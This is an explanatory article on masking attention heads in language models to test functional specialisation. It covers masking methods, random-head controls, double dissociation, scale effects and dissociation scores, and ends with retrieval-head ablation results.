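# Masking Attention Heads to Test Functional Specialisation: Cross-Function Controls and What They Show

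## Attention heads, masking and the question of specialisation

Cross-function masking tests whether parts of a language model are specialised for particular abilities. Attention heads are small parallel units in the model that carry information from one place in a text to another. A researcher chooses a group of heads that seem to serve one ability, switches them off, and measures that ability alongside at least one other. If the heads serve the retrieval of facts from the prompt, for instance, switching them off should impair retrieval more than it impairs arithmetic or the recall of facts from training. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what the internal parts of neural networks compute. It extends an older and simpler experiment, called masking or ablation, in which researchers remove heads and measure the effect on a single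 ability.

### What an attention head does

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. Each position's vector at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

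An attention block consists of several heads. To update position $i$, a head first multiplies the state $x_j$ at each position up to $i$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector. It also computes an attention weight $A_{ij}$ for each of those positions by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

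$$a_h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

The attention weights determine which tokens a head reads from, while what it writes depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. For example, a head may read from the word "Paris" and write a vector that makes "France" more likely as the next word.

Model code usually joins the weighted averages of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's average by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so the block's output is $\sum_h a_h(x)$. Masking a head changes one term of that sum, provided the code intervenes before the multiplication, while the heads are still separate.

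Much of this research uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives dimensions that work out to 5,120 heads for the 70B model and 16,128 for the 405B model. GPT-2 small, an older model still often used as a test case, has 144. Researchers label heads by layer and position, so L16H21 is head 21 of layer 16. In the Llama 3 models, heads in the same layer are not wholly independent, because each layer has only eight sets of keys and values. In the 8B model, four heads share each set.

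### Ways of masking a head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch $\xi_h$ in front of each head's output:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h \xi_h\, a_h(x)$$

With every switch at 1 the model runs normally, and setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes head $h$. Some studies use a very small number instead. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, multiply the head's values by 0.001, which shrinks its output a thousandfold and comes to nearly the same thing. Other methods put a different vector in the place of the head's output:

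| Masking | What takes the place of $a_h(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Near-zero | $\epsilon\, a_h(x)$, for example with $\epsilon = 0.001$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a_h(X')]$, the head's average output over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | $a_h(X')$, its output on another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | $a_h(\pi(x))$, its output on a version of the same prompt without the relevant information |

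The counterfactual method needs a prompt whose details a researcher can change without changing its structure. In a standard test, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that Mary gave the apple to someone, and has to supply "John". The altered prompt $\pi(x)$ keeps the sentence but replaces the names with random ones. For open-ended tasks, an altered prompt like this may be hard or impossible to write, which is partly why the cruder methods are popular.

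The choice between zero and mean masking affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into its average across prompts and its deviation from that average, $a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$. Zero masking removes both parts, while mean masking removes only $\delta_h(x)$. A head that writes almost the same vector for every prompt could therefore appear essential under zero masking but unimportant under mean masking, even though it provides no information about the prompt.

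Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute the damage from masking a head to deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the head supplied. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement, which sends later layers a misleading signal or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement vector that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the median component's damage under this "optimal" replacement was 11.1% of its damage under zero masking and 33.0% of its damage under mean masking. By that measure, most of the damage from zero masking on this task was spoofing. The figures come from one small model and one task, and they cover MLP blocks as well as heads, but they are a good reason not to treat the size of a performance drop as a measure of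 how much a head contributes.

Zero masking is still common. In preliminary work for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-masking variants often barely separated one group of heads from another, so the study used zero masking and took a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. It is also not always clear from a method's name what it changes inside the model. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), "mean-ablation" replaces the head's query vector with an average. The head still writes to the residual stream, but the current token no longer affects where the head attends.

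### Ways of choosing heads

With 1,024 heads, there are too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers need a rule for picking candidates. Some rules rank heads by their attention weights. The best-known example is the retrieval score from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The score is based on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the researcher hides a short statement (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The needle must be something the model could not know from training, so that a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

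One of the needles recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Suppose that the model, when asked, answers correctly, one token at a time. At the step where it produces "sandwich", the researcher looks up which input token receives the head's largest attention weight. The step counts as a copy only if that token lies inside the needle and is itself "sandwich". A head that looks at "Dolores" at this moment gets no credit, even though "Dolores" is also in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

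$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

If the needle is shortened to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and each word is one token, it has six tokens. A head that copies "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", and attends to the first token of the prompt during the other three steps, scores 3/6, or 0.5.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, combining three sets of needle and haystack, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed, or roughly 30 to 60 in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The cut-off is a convention, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as a setting the experimenter chooses.

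The retrieval score detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up each head's attention from the words of a question to the relevant passages, using realistic questions over long texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight heads ranked in the top 32 on both measures.

Gema and colleagues object to both kinds of score on the ground that attention weights leave out what a head writes. Their own score multiplies the two together. For a head that reads position $j$ while the model produces the correct token $y$, they compute

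$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\left(A_j\, W_O W_V x_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's preference for $y$. They sum $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtract the sum over the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. Their illustration has a needle that mentions the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is the name Yuki. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about 0. Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and reaches a $\phi$ of 1.3. A ranking by attention picks the wrong head.

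A second approach trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activity. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o split 570 questions into 3,402 subquestions and label each with one of eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall (answering from what the model learned in training) and mathematical calculation. Human annotators then checked the labels. The probe learned to predict these labels from the heads' outputs as the model answered. A head's importance for a function is the average of its output multiplied by the gradient of the probe's score for that function, which is how steeply the score changes with the output. This measures how much the head contributes to the predictions of the probe, which is not part of the model. A head whose output merely reflects the presence of numbers in the question could help to identify mathematical subquestions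 without doing any calculation.

Gradients can also be taken on the model's own error. Michel and colleagues rank heads by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on input $x$ and $\xi_h$ is the switch from the masking formula. The score estimates how sensitive the loss is to a slight turn of the switch, and a single forward and backward pass through the model yields it for every head at once. The absolute value stops examples on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it harms. The weakness, which Li and Janson point out for gradient methods in general, is that a slope is a local quantity. In a strongly nonlinear model it can be a poor guide to what happens when the switch goes all the way to zero.

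The most direct approach is to mask heads and select those whose removal does the most damage. Michel and colleagues masked one head at a time in a translation model and found that only 8 of its 96 encoder heads changed translation quality significantly, half of them for the better. Because most heads have little measurable effect when masked alone, later studies tend to mask groups, but finding the right group takes many evaluations. Choosing five heads of Llama 3.1 8B greedily, one at a time, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduce this to one or two hundred. They mask many random subsets of heads, record the accuracy each time, and fit a regression that explains the accuracies with as few heads as possible, assuming that the effects of the important heads roughly add up. On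 school mathematics problems, masking their five heads did almost as much damage as masking the greedy five (48.4 points against 55.4). The selection of heads was less stable, and with 100 evaluations it included on average only a third of the top five from one-at-a-time masking.

Activation patching, a related technique, copies one component's activity from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt and measures the change in the answer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two fast approximations of patching to select heads and MLP blocks for six tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either set. Sets selected for the same task by the two approximations had an index of only 0.23, while sets selected for different tasks by the more common approximation reached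 0.56. A phrase like "the retrieval heads of this model" is therefore incomplete without the method used to find them.

### The random-head control

Removing 50 heads might do some harm whichever 50 they are. The random-head control measures that general harm by masking the same number of randomly chosen heads and repeating the test. Wu and colleagues used it to show that masking top-scoring retrieval heads hurts needle retrieval far more than masking other heads. In *HydraHead* (2026), masking roughly the top 1% of the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B made needle retrieval collapse, while accuracy under random masking stayed far higher at every number of heads masked.

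A single random draw of control heads may have an unusually large or small effect, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) averages five draws and gives a confidence interval. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,000 draws. Huang masked each head of GPT-2 small in turn on a word-copying task, took the five with the largest effects, and measured those again on fresh examples. On average, masking one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for random sets of five was 0.029, and none of the 1,000 sets had an average as high as that of the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of $(0+1)/(1000+1)$, or about 0.001.

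Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, whose output feeds every later layer. A uniform draw compares these heads mostly with later ones, so Huang added a control that draws replacements from the same layers. Its average was somewhat higher than the uniform draw's, at 0.051, but the chosen heads were still far above it. Li and Subramani, whose sets mix heads with MLP blocks, use a random set with the same number of each. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also tries to match the overall damage. In that study, random sets of 25 heads lowered the model's log-probability more than a set of 130 "repetition" heads did, so masking equal numbers of heads may not do equal damage.

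Even a well-matched random control cannot show that a head is specialised, because masking a head that every task needs will also do more damage than masking random heads. Bair and colleagues found several such "universal heads". Masking L1H29 alone in Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, coding scores by 63.4 and general benchmarks by 37.9, though it left swearing and rhyming unharmed. A search for heads whose masking harms mathematics would rank L1H29 near the top. But on one coding benchmark the masked model returned the same function for testing prime numbers whatever the question was, so it had lost something more basic than mathematics. Bair and colleagues list three universal heads in this model, and a random set of five heads contains at least one of them only about 1.5% of the time, so the control will almost always look harmless by comparison.

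Li and Subramani found a similar common core in Llama 3.2 3B. Seventeen components were selected for all six tasks, and three of them were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to the words relevant to the current task.

### Importance, specialisation and modularity

When a researcher masks a set of heads $S$, performance on task $T$ drops by some amount $D_T(S)$. A random-head control compares $D_T(H)$ for the chosen heads $H$ with $D_T(R)$ for random heads $R$. If $D_T(H)$ is clearly larger, the chosen heads are important to task $T$. The comparison covers only that task, so it doesn't show whether the heads also matter for others.

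Functional specialisation is the claim that a set of heads matters more to one function than to others, so testing for it requires a second function. A researcher can mask the retrieval heads and measure performance on an off-target task, one that they are not supposed to serve, or mask the heads found for another function and measure retrieval. Published accounts do not always distinguish specialisation from importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that ablation studies "conclusively demonstrate" specialisation. Of its two main examples, the first provides the right kind of evidence, because removing induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, impairs learning from examples in the prompt but spares other abilities. In the second, certain heads of GPT-2 proved necessary for the Mary-and-John task while the remaining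 heads contributed little to it, which shows only that those heads are important for that task. Huang's ladder of causal evidence ranks importance (an "intervention effect") below specialisation (a "specific causal contribution").

A model as a whole is modular if largely separate parts carry out its functions and can work or fail independently. A model can have specialised heads without being modular in this sense. Bair and colleagues describe their results as revealing a modular organisation, since masking five heads could cripple one ability and leave general performance nearly intact. But when they kept the task-specific heads and masked most of the others in preliminary experiments, the model did the task poorly. The task-specific heads were necessary but not sufficient, and the task also depended on other parts of the network. If those parts also serve other tasks, as the universal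 heads do, then mathematics and coding could each have heads of their own and still fail together.

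## The logic of comparing damage across functions

The smallest experiment that can test for specialisation has two tasks and two sets of heads. Suppose task A asks a model to retrieve facts from the prompt and task B asks it to recall facts from training. A researcher selects a set of heads for each task, $H_A$ and $H_B$, masks one set at a time, and tests the model on both tasks each time. Subtracting each result from the unmasked model's score gives four drops in performance:

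| | Drop on task A | Drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask $H_A$ | $D_A(H_A)$ | $D_B(H_A)$ |
| Mask $H_B$ | $D_A(H_B)$ | $D_B(H_B)$ |

### Columns and rows

Reading down a column gives the head-set contrast, which keeps the task fixed and compares the damage from its own heads with the damage from the other task's heads:

$$\text{task A: } D_A(H_A)-D_A(H_B) \qquad\quad \text{task B: } D_B(H_B)-D_B(H_A)$$

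Some tasks are fragile, meaning that masking almost any group of heads ruins them. A fragile task has two large drops in its column, but subtraction removes what they have in common, so fragility alone cannot make a head-set contrast positive. A universal head, one that matters to every task, can make the contrast positive. If $H_A$ contained a universal head such as L1H29, masking $H_A$ might well hurt retrieval more than masking $H_B$ did, but it would probably hurt recall more too.

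Reading along a row gives the task contrast, which keeps the heads fixed and compares the damage to their own task with the damage to the other one:

$$H_A\text{: } D_A(H_A)-D_B(H_A) \qquad\quad H_B\text{: } D_B(H_B)-D_A(H_B)$$

Masking a set of universal heads heavily damages performance on every task, so general importance alone does not produce a large task contrast. A fragile task does produce one, because its performance drops more than a sturdy task's whichever heads the researcher masks.

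The two head-set contrasts and the two task contrasts have the same sum, since they rearrange the same four numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
&[D_A(H_A)-D_A(H_B)]+[D_B(H_B)-D_B(H_A)]\\
&\quad=[D_A(H_A)-D_B(H_A)]+[D_B(H_B)-D_A(H_B)]
\end{aligned}$$

Statisticians call this sum the interaction. If it is positive, at least one head-set contrast and at least one task contrast must be positive, but the other two contrasts can have either sign. Here is an invented table, in percentage points, in which both task contrasts are positive and one head-set contrast is not:

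| | Drop on task A | Drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask $H_A$ | 20 | 5 |
| Mask $H_B$ | 30 | 60 |

Masking $H_A$ hurts task A 15 points more than task B, and masking $H_B$ hurts task B 30 points more than task A. But masking $H_B$ hurts task A 10 points more than masking task A's own heads does, so the head-set contrast is −10 on task A, compared with 55 on task B. A researcher who looked only along the rows would miss this and report two specialised sets. The two row differences sum to 45, as do the two head-set contrasts.

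The opposite can happen too, and does in an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*. They trained transformers on pairs of tasks, ranked the heads for each task with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, and masked the top 30%. One pair combined AG's News, in which the model sorts news items into four topics, with QNLI, in which it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Their accuracies give these drops, in percentage points:

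| | Drop on AG's News | Drop on QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mask AG's News heads | 8.2 | 26.1 |
| Mask QNLI heads | 1.7 | 38.2 |

Both head-set contrasts are positive, at 6.5 points for AG's News and 12.1 for QNLI. But the task contrast for the AG's News heads is −17.9, because masking them lowers the QNLI score by about three times as many points as the AG's News score. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training a model on five tasks at once, and they suggest that tasks with two sentences as input depend more on attention. Masking any task's top heads lowered accuracy on the three two-sentence tasks by at least 10 points, whereas masking random heads lowered it by only 2 to 5. On that reading, the AG's News heads matter more to AG's News than the QNLI heads do, but masking heads that matter to either task lowers the QNLI score more.

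### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same difficulty with brain injuries, and researchers who study attention heads have borrowed their vocabulary. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the central idea to a 1955 article by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs a patient's ability to tell visual patterns apart. If the patient can still tell objects apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber pointed out that visual discrimination might simply be more vulnerable to temporal-lobe damage than discrimination by touch. Better evidence would come from a second patient, with an injury elsewhere in the brain, who could still tell patterns apart by sight but could not tell objects apart by touch. Teuber called the two cases together a double dissociation.

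A well-known example concerns memory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but could still repeat six digits in order. Most psychologists then thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term storage, and HM fitted that model, since an injury to the later stage would spare the earlier one. The patient KF, who had a head injury, did not fit it, because KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits and yet learned new material normally. According to Davies, the case shifted support towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

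In a masking experiment, the model with $H_A$ masked corresponds to one patient and the model with $H_B$ masked to the other. This comparison is cleaner than the medical one in at least one respect, because a researcher can mask each set of heads separately in the same model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that their two patients had similarly organised minds before they were injured.

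If "impaired" means scoring below a fixed cut-off, a patient could count as impaired on one task but not on the other even though the two scores barely differ. Davies cites a proposal by John Crawford and colleagues that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks. The same problem arises when researchers describe a masked model as "intact" on one benchmark and "degraded" on another.

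### One resource and two tasks

Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* set out much of this logic, gave a reason to distrust single dissociations. A patient may be able to read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder and a damaged reading system would fail on them first. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact, because both tasks depend on the same resource and damage that reduces it impairs the more demanding task first.

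A language model could produce the same pattern. Finding one sentence in a 50,000-token document may require several heads to work precisely, while naming the capital of France may still be possible after almost any disturbance. Masking heads that both tasks use could then make the model fail at the search but still name the capital correctly. The result would look like evidence for retrieval heads even if no head was specialised for retrieval.

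A single resource cannot make each of two tasks harder than the other, but Shallice showed that it can still explain a double dissociation if the researcher compares only each patient's own two scores, which amounts to using task contrasts. The result depends on how performance on each task changes as the resource shrinks. Performance on one task may decline steadily, while performance on the other holds up under slight damage and then collapses.

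The invented table above fits this account exactly. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, and masking $H_A$ destroys 20% of it while masking $H_B$ destroys 30%. Task A loses one point for each percent destroyed, which gives drops of 20 and 30. Task B barely changes until a quarter of the resource is gone and then fails abruptly, which gives drops of 5 and 60. Both task contrasts are positive, even though masking $H_A$ and masking $H_B$ differ only in how much of the same resource they destroy.

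If losing more of a single shared resource never improves performance on either task, that resource alone cannot make both head-set contrasts positive, whatever the shape of the two curves. If masking $H_A$ removes more of the resource than masking $H_B$, performance on task B must be at least as poor with $H_A$ masked as with $H_B$ masked, so the head-set contrast on task B is zero or negative. If masking $H_B$ removes more, the same reasoning applies to task A.

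For this reason, Davies calls the between-patient comparison crucial and treats the traditional requirement that each patient perform normally on the spared task as less important. Two patients can each show a dissociation, normal on one task and impaired on the other, without differing significantly from each other on both tasks. Even a successful comparison does not prove that the mind, or a model, has separate modules, because it excludes only one of the rival explanations.

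### Equal damage on unequal scales

Task contrasts have another weakness. They subtract a drop on one task from a drop on another, as if a percentage point meant the same thing on both. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. When only two answers are possible, the probability $p$ of the right one depends on the gap $g$ between its logit and the wrong answer's:

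$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.73 on task A and 0.98 on task B, and masking a set of heads reduces the logit gap between the right and wrong answers by 2 on both tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before masking | 0.99 | 3.89 |
| Gap after masking | −1.01 | 1.89 |
| Accuracy before masking | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy after masking | 0.27 | 0.87 |
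| Drop | 46 points | 11 points |

Both tasks lose 2 logits, but the task contrast is 35 points. Task B started with such high accuracy that the loss lowered its accuracy only slightly, whereas task A started near the steep middle of the curve, where the same loss has a much larger effect. Dividing each drop by the starting accuracy, a common remedy, widens the gap, giving relative drops of 63% for task A and 11% for task B.

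A change of scale can even reverse which task appears more damaged. If masking had lowered task B's score to 0.80, its loss would have been 18 points, far less than task A's 46. But in logits, task B would have lost 2.5 and task A only 2.

Psychologists know this difficulty from *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978), which argues that a response probability is interesting only insofar as it reflects an underlying quantity, such as memory strength. Conclusions therefore depend on how the probability maps onto that quantity. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal in speed but not in time saved, although both are valid measures.

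Any curved relation between what a researcher measures and what interests them can create an interaction or make one disappear, even when no score is near a ceiling, as the accuracy of 0.98 is, or near a floor. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceilings and floors as symptoms of this more general problem. In a standard model of decision-making, an increase in response time from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger loss in the quality of evidence than an increase from 600 to 650, though neither pair of times needs to be near a limit.

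Logits may not be the right scale for a language model either. They suit the two-answer example because the model computes them from the residual stream, which every head adds to. But later layers transform what each head adds, and a benchmark's accuracy averages over questions of different difficulty.

Head-set contrasts do not depend on choosing correctly. Write $P_T(S)$ for performance on task $T$ when the heads in $S$ are masked. Because both drops start from the same unmasked score, it cancels:

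$$D_A(H_A)-D_A(H_B)=P_A(H_B)-P_A(H_A)$$

The contrast is positive whenever the model does worse on task A with $H_A$ masked than with $H_B$ masked. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as converting accuracy into logits, can change the size of the contrast but not its sign, because the worse score stays worse. The sign of a task contrast, however, can depend on which scales the researcher picks, because each task can have its own scale.

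Specialisation is therefore harder to measure than its definition suggests. The claim "These heads matter more to retrieval than to arithmetic" compares entries within a row of the table, and the result depends on the scale used to measure damage to each function. Without settling the scale, a researcher can still establish that masking these heads hurts retrieval more than masking the arithmetic heads does, and that the reverse holds for arithmetic.

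### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, turned this idea into a general test. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which is any non-monotonic relation between performance on two tasks, meaning one that changes direction.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), define the pattern as two findings together. Between one pair of conditions, performance on both tasks moves in the same direction. Between another pair, it moves in opposite directions. The QNLI experiment contains both:

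| Condition | AG's News accuracy | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No heads masked | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| AG's News heads masked | 85.9% | 65.0% |
| QNLI heads masked | 92.4% | 53.0% |

Both accuracies fall from the first row to the second. Accuracy on AG's News then rises from the second row to the third, while accuracy on QNLI falls further.

The proof that one process cannot do this is short. Let $p$ be the efficiency of a single process, and let performance on the two tasks be $t_1=g_1(p)$ and $t_2=g_2(p)$, where both functions are monotonic. Then

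$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=\frac{dt_2}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dt_1}$$

Neither factor on the right changes sign, so their product does not either. As performance on one task rises, performance on the other must therefore always rise or always fall. If one task were plotted against the other, all the conditions would lie on a single rising or falling curve. The three conditions of the QNLI experiment do not lie on such a curve.

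If a more efficient process can only help both tasks, then a change in a single process cannot improve performance on one task and worsen it on the other. Under that assumption, two positive head-set contrasts are enough to rule out a single process, because they mean that switching from one masked set to the other has this effect. The measured differences must be larger than noise would produce.

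Dunn and Kirsner went further and held that reversed association requires processes that are functionally independent, so that one is not simply a function of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Let the first task depend on the sum of two processes, $t_1=p_1+p_2$, and tie the second process to the first by $p_2=-p_1^2$. The result is

$$t_1=p_1-p_1^2$$

which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task simply rises with $p_1$, the pair will show a reversed association even though one process completely determines the other. For attention heads, the pattern is thus evidence that masking affects more than one thing in the model, but not that those things can vary independently.

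The proof also depends on the assumption that each task is monotonic. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, argue that this is much milder than the usual assumption that scores are proportional to the underlying quantity, but they accept that it can fail. Their example is response bias in yes-or-no tasks, where accuracy may be highest when a person has a moderate tendency to say yes, and lower when that tendency is weaker or stronger. A masked language model could easily develop such a bias. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, a model that always gave the same one would score close to 50% if the two were equally common, regardless of its ability to do the task. Dunn and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to record the rate of yes answers separately for items where yes is correct and items where it is wrong, since both rates increase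 with the bias.

Dunn and colleagues object more strongly to dissociations that rest on finding no effect, which they conclude have no evidential value for deciding how many processes there are. Suppose that masking the retrieval heads lowers retrieval performance and leaves arithmetic unchanged. A slight fall in arithmetic would fit a single resource, but a slight rise would mean that the two tasks had moved in opposite directions. The null result lies on the boundary between these outcomes. This problem matters less in a full two-by-two table, because the researcher can compare the two masked models with each other and need not show that any drop is zero.

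Testing more off-target tasks does not necessarily strengthen the evidence for specialisation. The psychologist F. Gregory Ashby argued that ten dissociations, each weak evidence alone, together strongly support a theory with several systems if it correctly predicts them and no single-system theory can account for them all. Dunn and colleagues reply that ten or a hundred dissociations provide no support if each is consistent with a single underlying variable. Their argument applies to studies that mask retrieval heads and then test tasks such as arithmetic, geography and grammar. If retrieval over long texts is more fragile than every off-target task, the results cannot show whether the masked heads are specialised or provide a general resource, however many tasks are tested. It would be more informative to add an off-target task that random masking damages at least as much as it damages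 retrieval.

### Two dissociation scores

Researchers often condense the comparison into a single number called a dissociation score, but they do not all compute the same thing. Li and colleagues use head-set contrasts. They divide performance after masking by performance before it and subtract the result for a task's own heads from the result for the other task's heads:

$$\mathrm{DS}_A=\frac{P_A(H_B)}{P_A(\varnothing)}-\frac{P_A(H_A)}{P_A(\varnothing)}=\frac{D_A(H_A)-D_A(H_B)}{P_A(\varnothing)}$$

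where $\varnothing$ means that no heads are masked. They compute $\mathrm{DS}_B$ in the same way and average the two. A double dissociation requires both scores to be positive, and Li and colleagues call the specialisation "distinct" if the average is at least 10%, a threshold they take from Shallice. For AG's News and QNLI the scores are 6.9% and 13.3%, with an average of 10.1%, so the pair just qualifies.

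The average can hide a lopsided result, since scores of 19.9% and 0.1% would also reach 10%. The definition of a single dissociation, which requires one score above 10% and the other below zero, is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that specialisation may have arisen for one task only. But it also appears when both drops in the first row are positive and exceed those in the second, as happens when $H_A$ contains universal heads and $H_B$ does not.

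With more than two tasks, Li and colleagues replace the single rival set with an average over all the others:

$$\mathrm{DS}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{P_i(H_j)}{P_i(\varnothing)}-\frac{P_i(H_i)}{P_i(\varnothing)}$$

A positive score based on the average for other sets of heads does not guarantee that masking a task's own heads does the most damage. If masking them lowers performance by 20% and masking three other sets lowers it by 25%, 5% and 5%, the average for the others is about 12%. The score is then about 8%, even though masking one of the other sets did more damage.

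Gema and colleagues give the same name to a task contrast. They mask the $k$ heads with the highest retrieval scores, which can be written $H_A^k$, and subtract the relative drop on tasks that need no retrieval from the relative drop on retrieval:

$$\mathrm{DS}(k)=\frac{D_A(H_A^k)}{P_A(\varnothing)}-\frac{D_B(H_A^k)}{P_B(\varnothing)}$$

Task A is a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the question shares little wording with the needle, so the model has to find the needle by its meaning. Performance is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the model's answer matches a reference text. Performance on task B is the mean accuracy on three tests: matching cities to countries, answering questions about well-known facts, and adding or subtracting two numbers. A score of 1 means that masking eliminated retrieval and left the average accuracy on the three task B tests unchanged.

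This version is much easier to use because it needs only one set of heads, but it leaves out half of the two-by-two table. Gema and colleagues compare their heads with random heads and with retrieval heads found by other methods. They do not mask a set selected for factual recall or arithmetic, so they cannot show that retrieval suffers more from losing retrieval heads than from losing heads that matter to another function. A fragile retrieval test could still explain their results. The random heads partly control for this, since masking them would also damage a test that was fragile to any masking. They do not rule out the possibility that retrieval is the first function to fail whenever a model loses important heads.

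The scale problem also applies here, because ROUGE-L and accuracy are different measures. One model, Qwen3-8B, starts at a ROUGE-L of only 0.401, so losing 0.1 is a relative drop of 25%, while losing 0.1 from an accuracy of 0.9 would be a drop of 11%. Averaging the other tests can also hide selective damage. If those three tests started at the same accuracy and masking caused a 30% relative drop in arithmetic but left the other two unaffected, the formula would give a drop of 10%.

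The score also mixes selectivity with strength. A set of heads scores 0.3 if masking it removes 30% of retrieval and nothing else, but 0.5 if masking it removes all of retrieval and half of everything else. Gema and colleagues compute the score for different numbers of masked heads, up to 50, and label the number with the highest score the most specific. Choosing the highest of several noisy values tends to overstate the result unless the researcher measures the chosen point again on new data.

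In the QNLI experiment, masking the AG's News heads lowers performance by 8.7% on AG's News and by 28.6% on QNLI, so this second formula gives AG's News a score of about −20%. On the same data, AG's News scores +6.9% under Li and colleagues' formula, and the pair counts as a double dissociation.

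## Masking one set of heads and testing several abilities

Most researchers who test for specialisation choose heads for one function, mask them, and run several tasks. This fills only one row of the two-by-two table, so it can show whether masking the chosen heads affects some tasks more than others, but it cannot compare these heads with those of another function. Many studies add a row by masking random heads and running the same tasks, which also gives a rough idea of how easily masking disrupts each task.

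### Retrieval heads and step-by-step reasoning

In an early example from 2024, Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads and looked at which abilities the models lost. Masking the top 50 heads (about 5% of the total) brought every model's score below 50 out of 100 on needles the researchers had not used to find the heads. Once the heads with retrieval scores above about 0.4 were masked, the models tended to recover only part of the needle, such as eating a sandwich but not sitting in Dolores Park. With more heads masked, they made up an answer, such as going to the beach. The invented answers were fluent, so the models could still write English.

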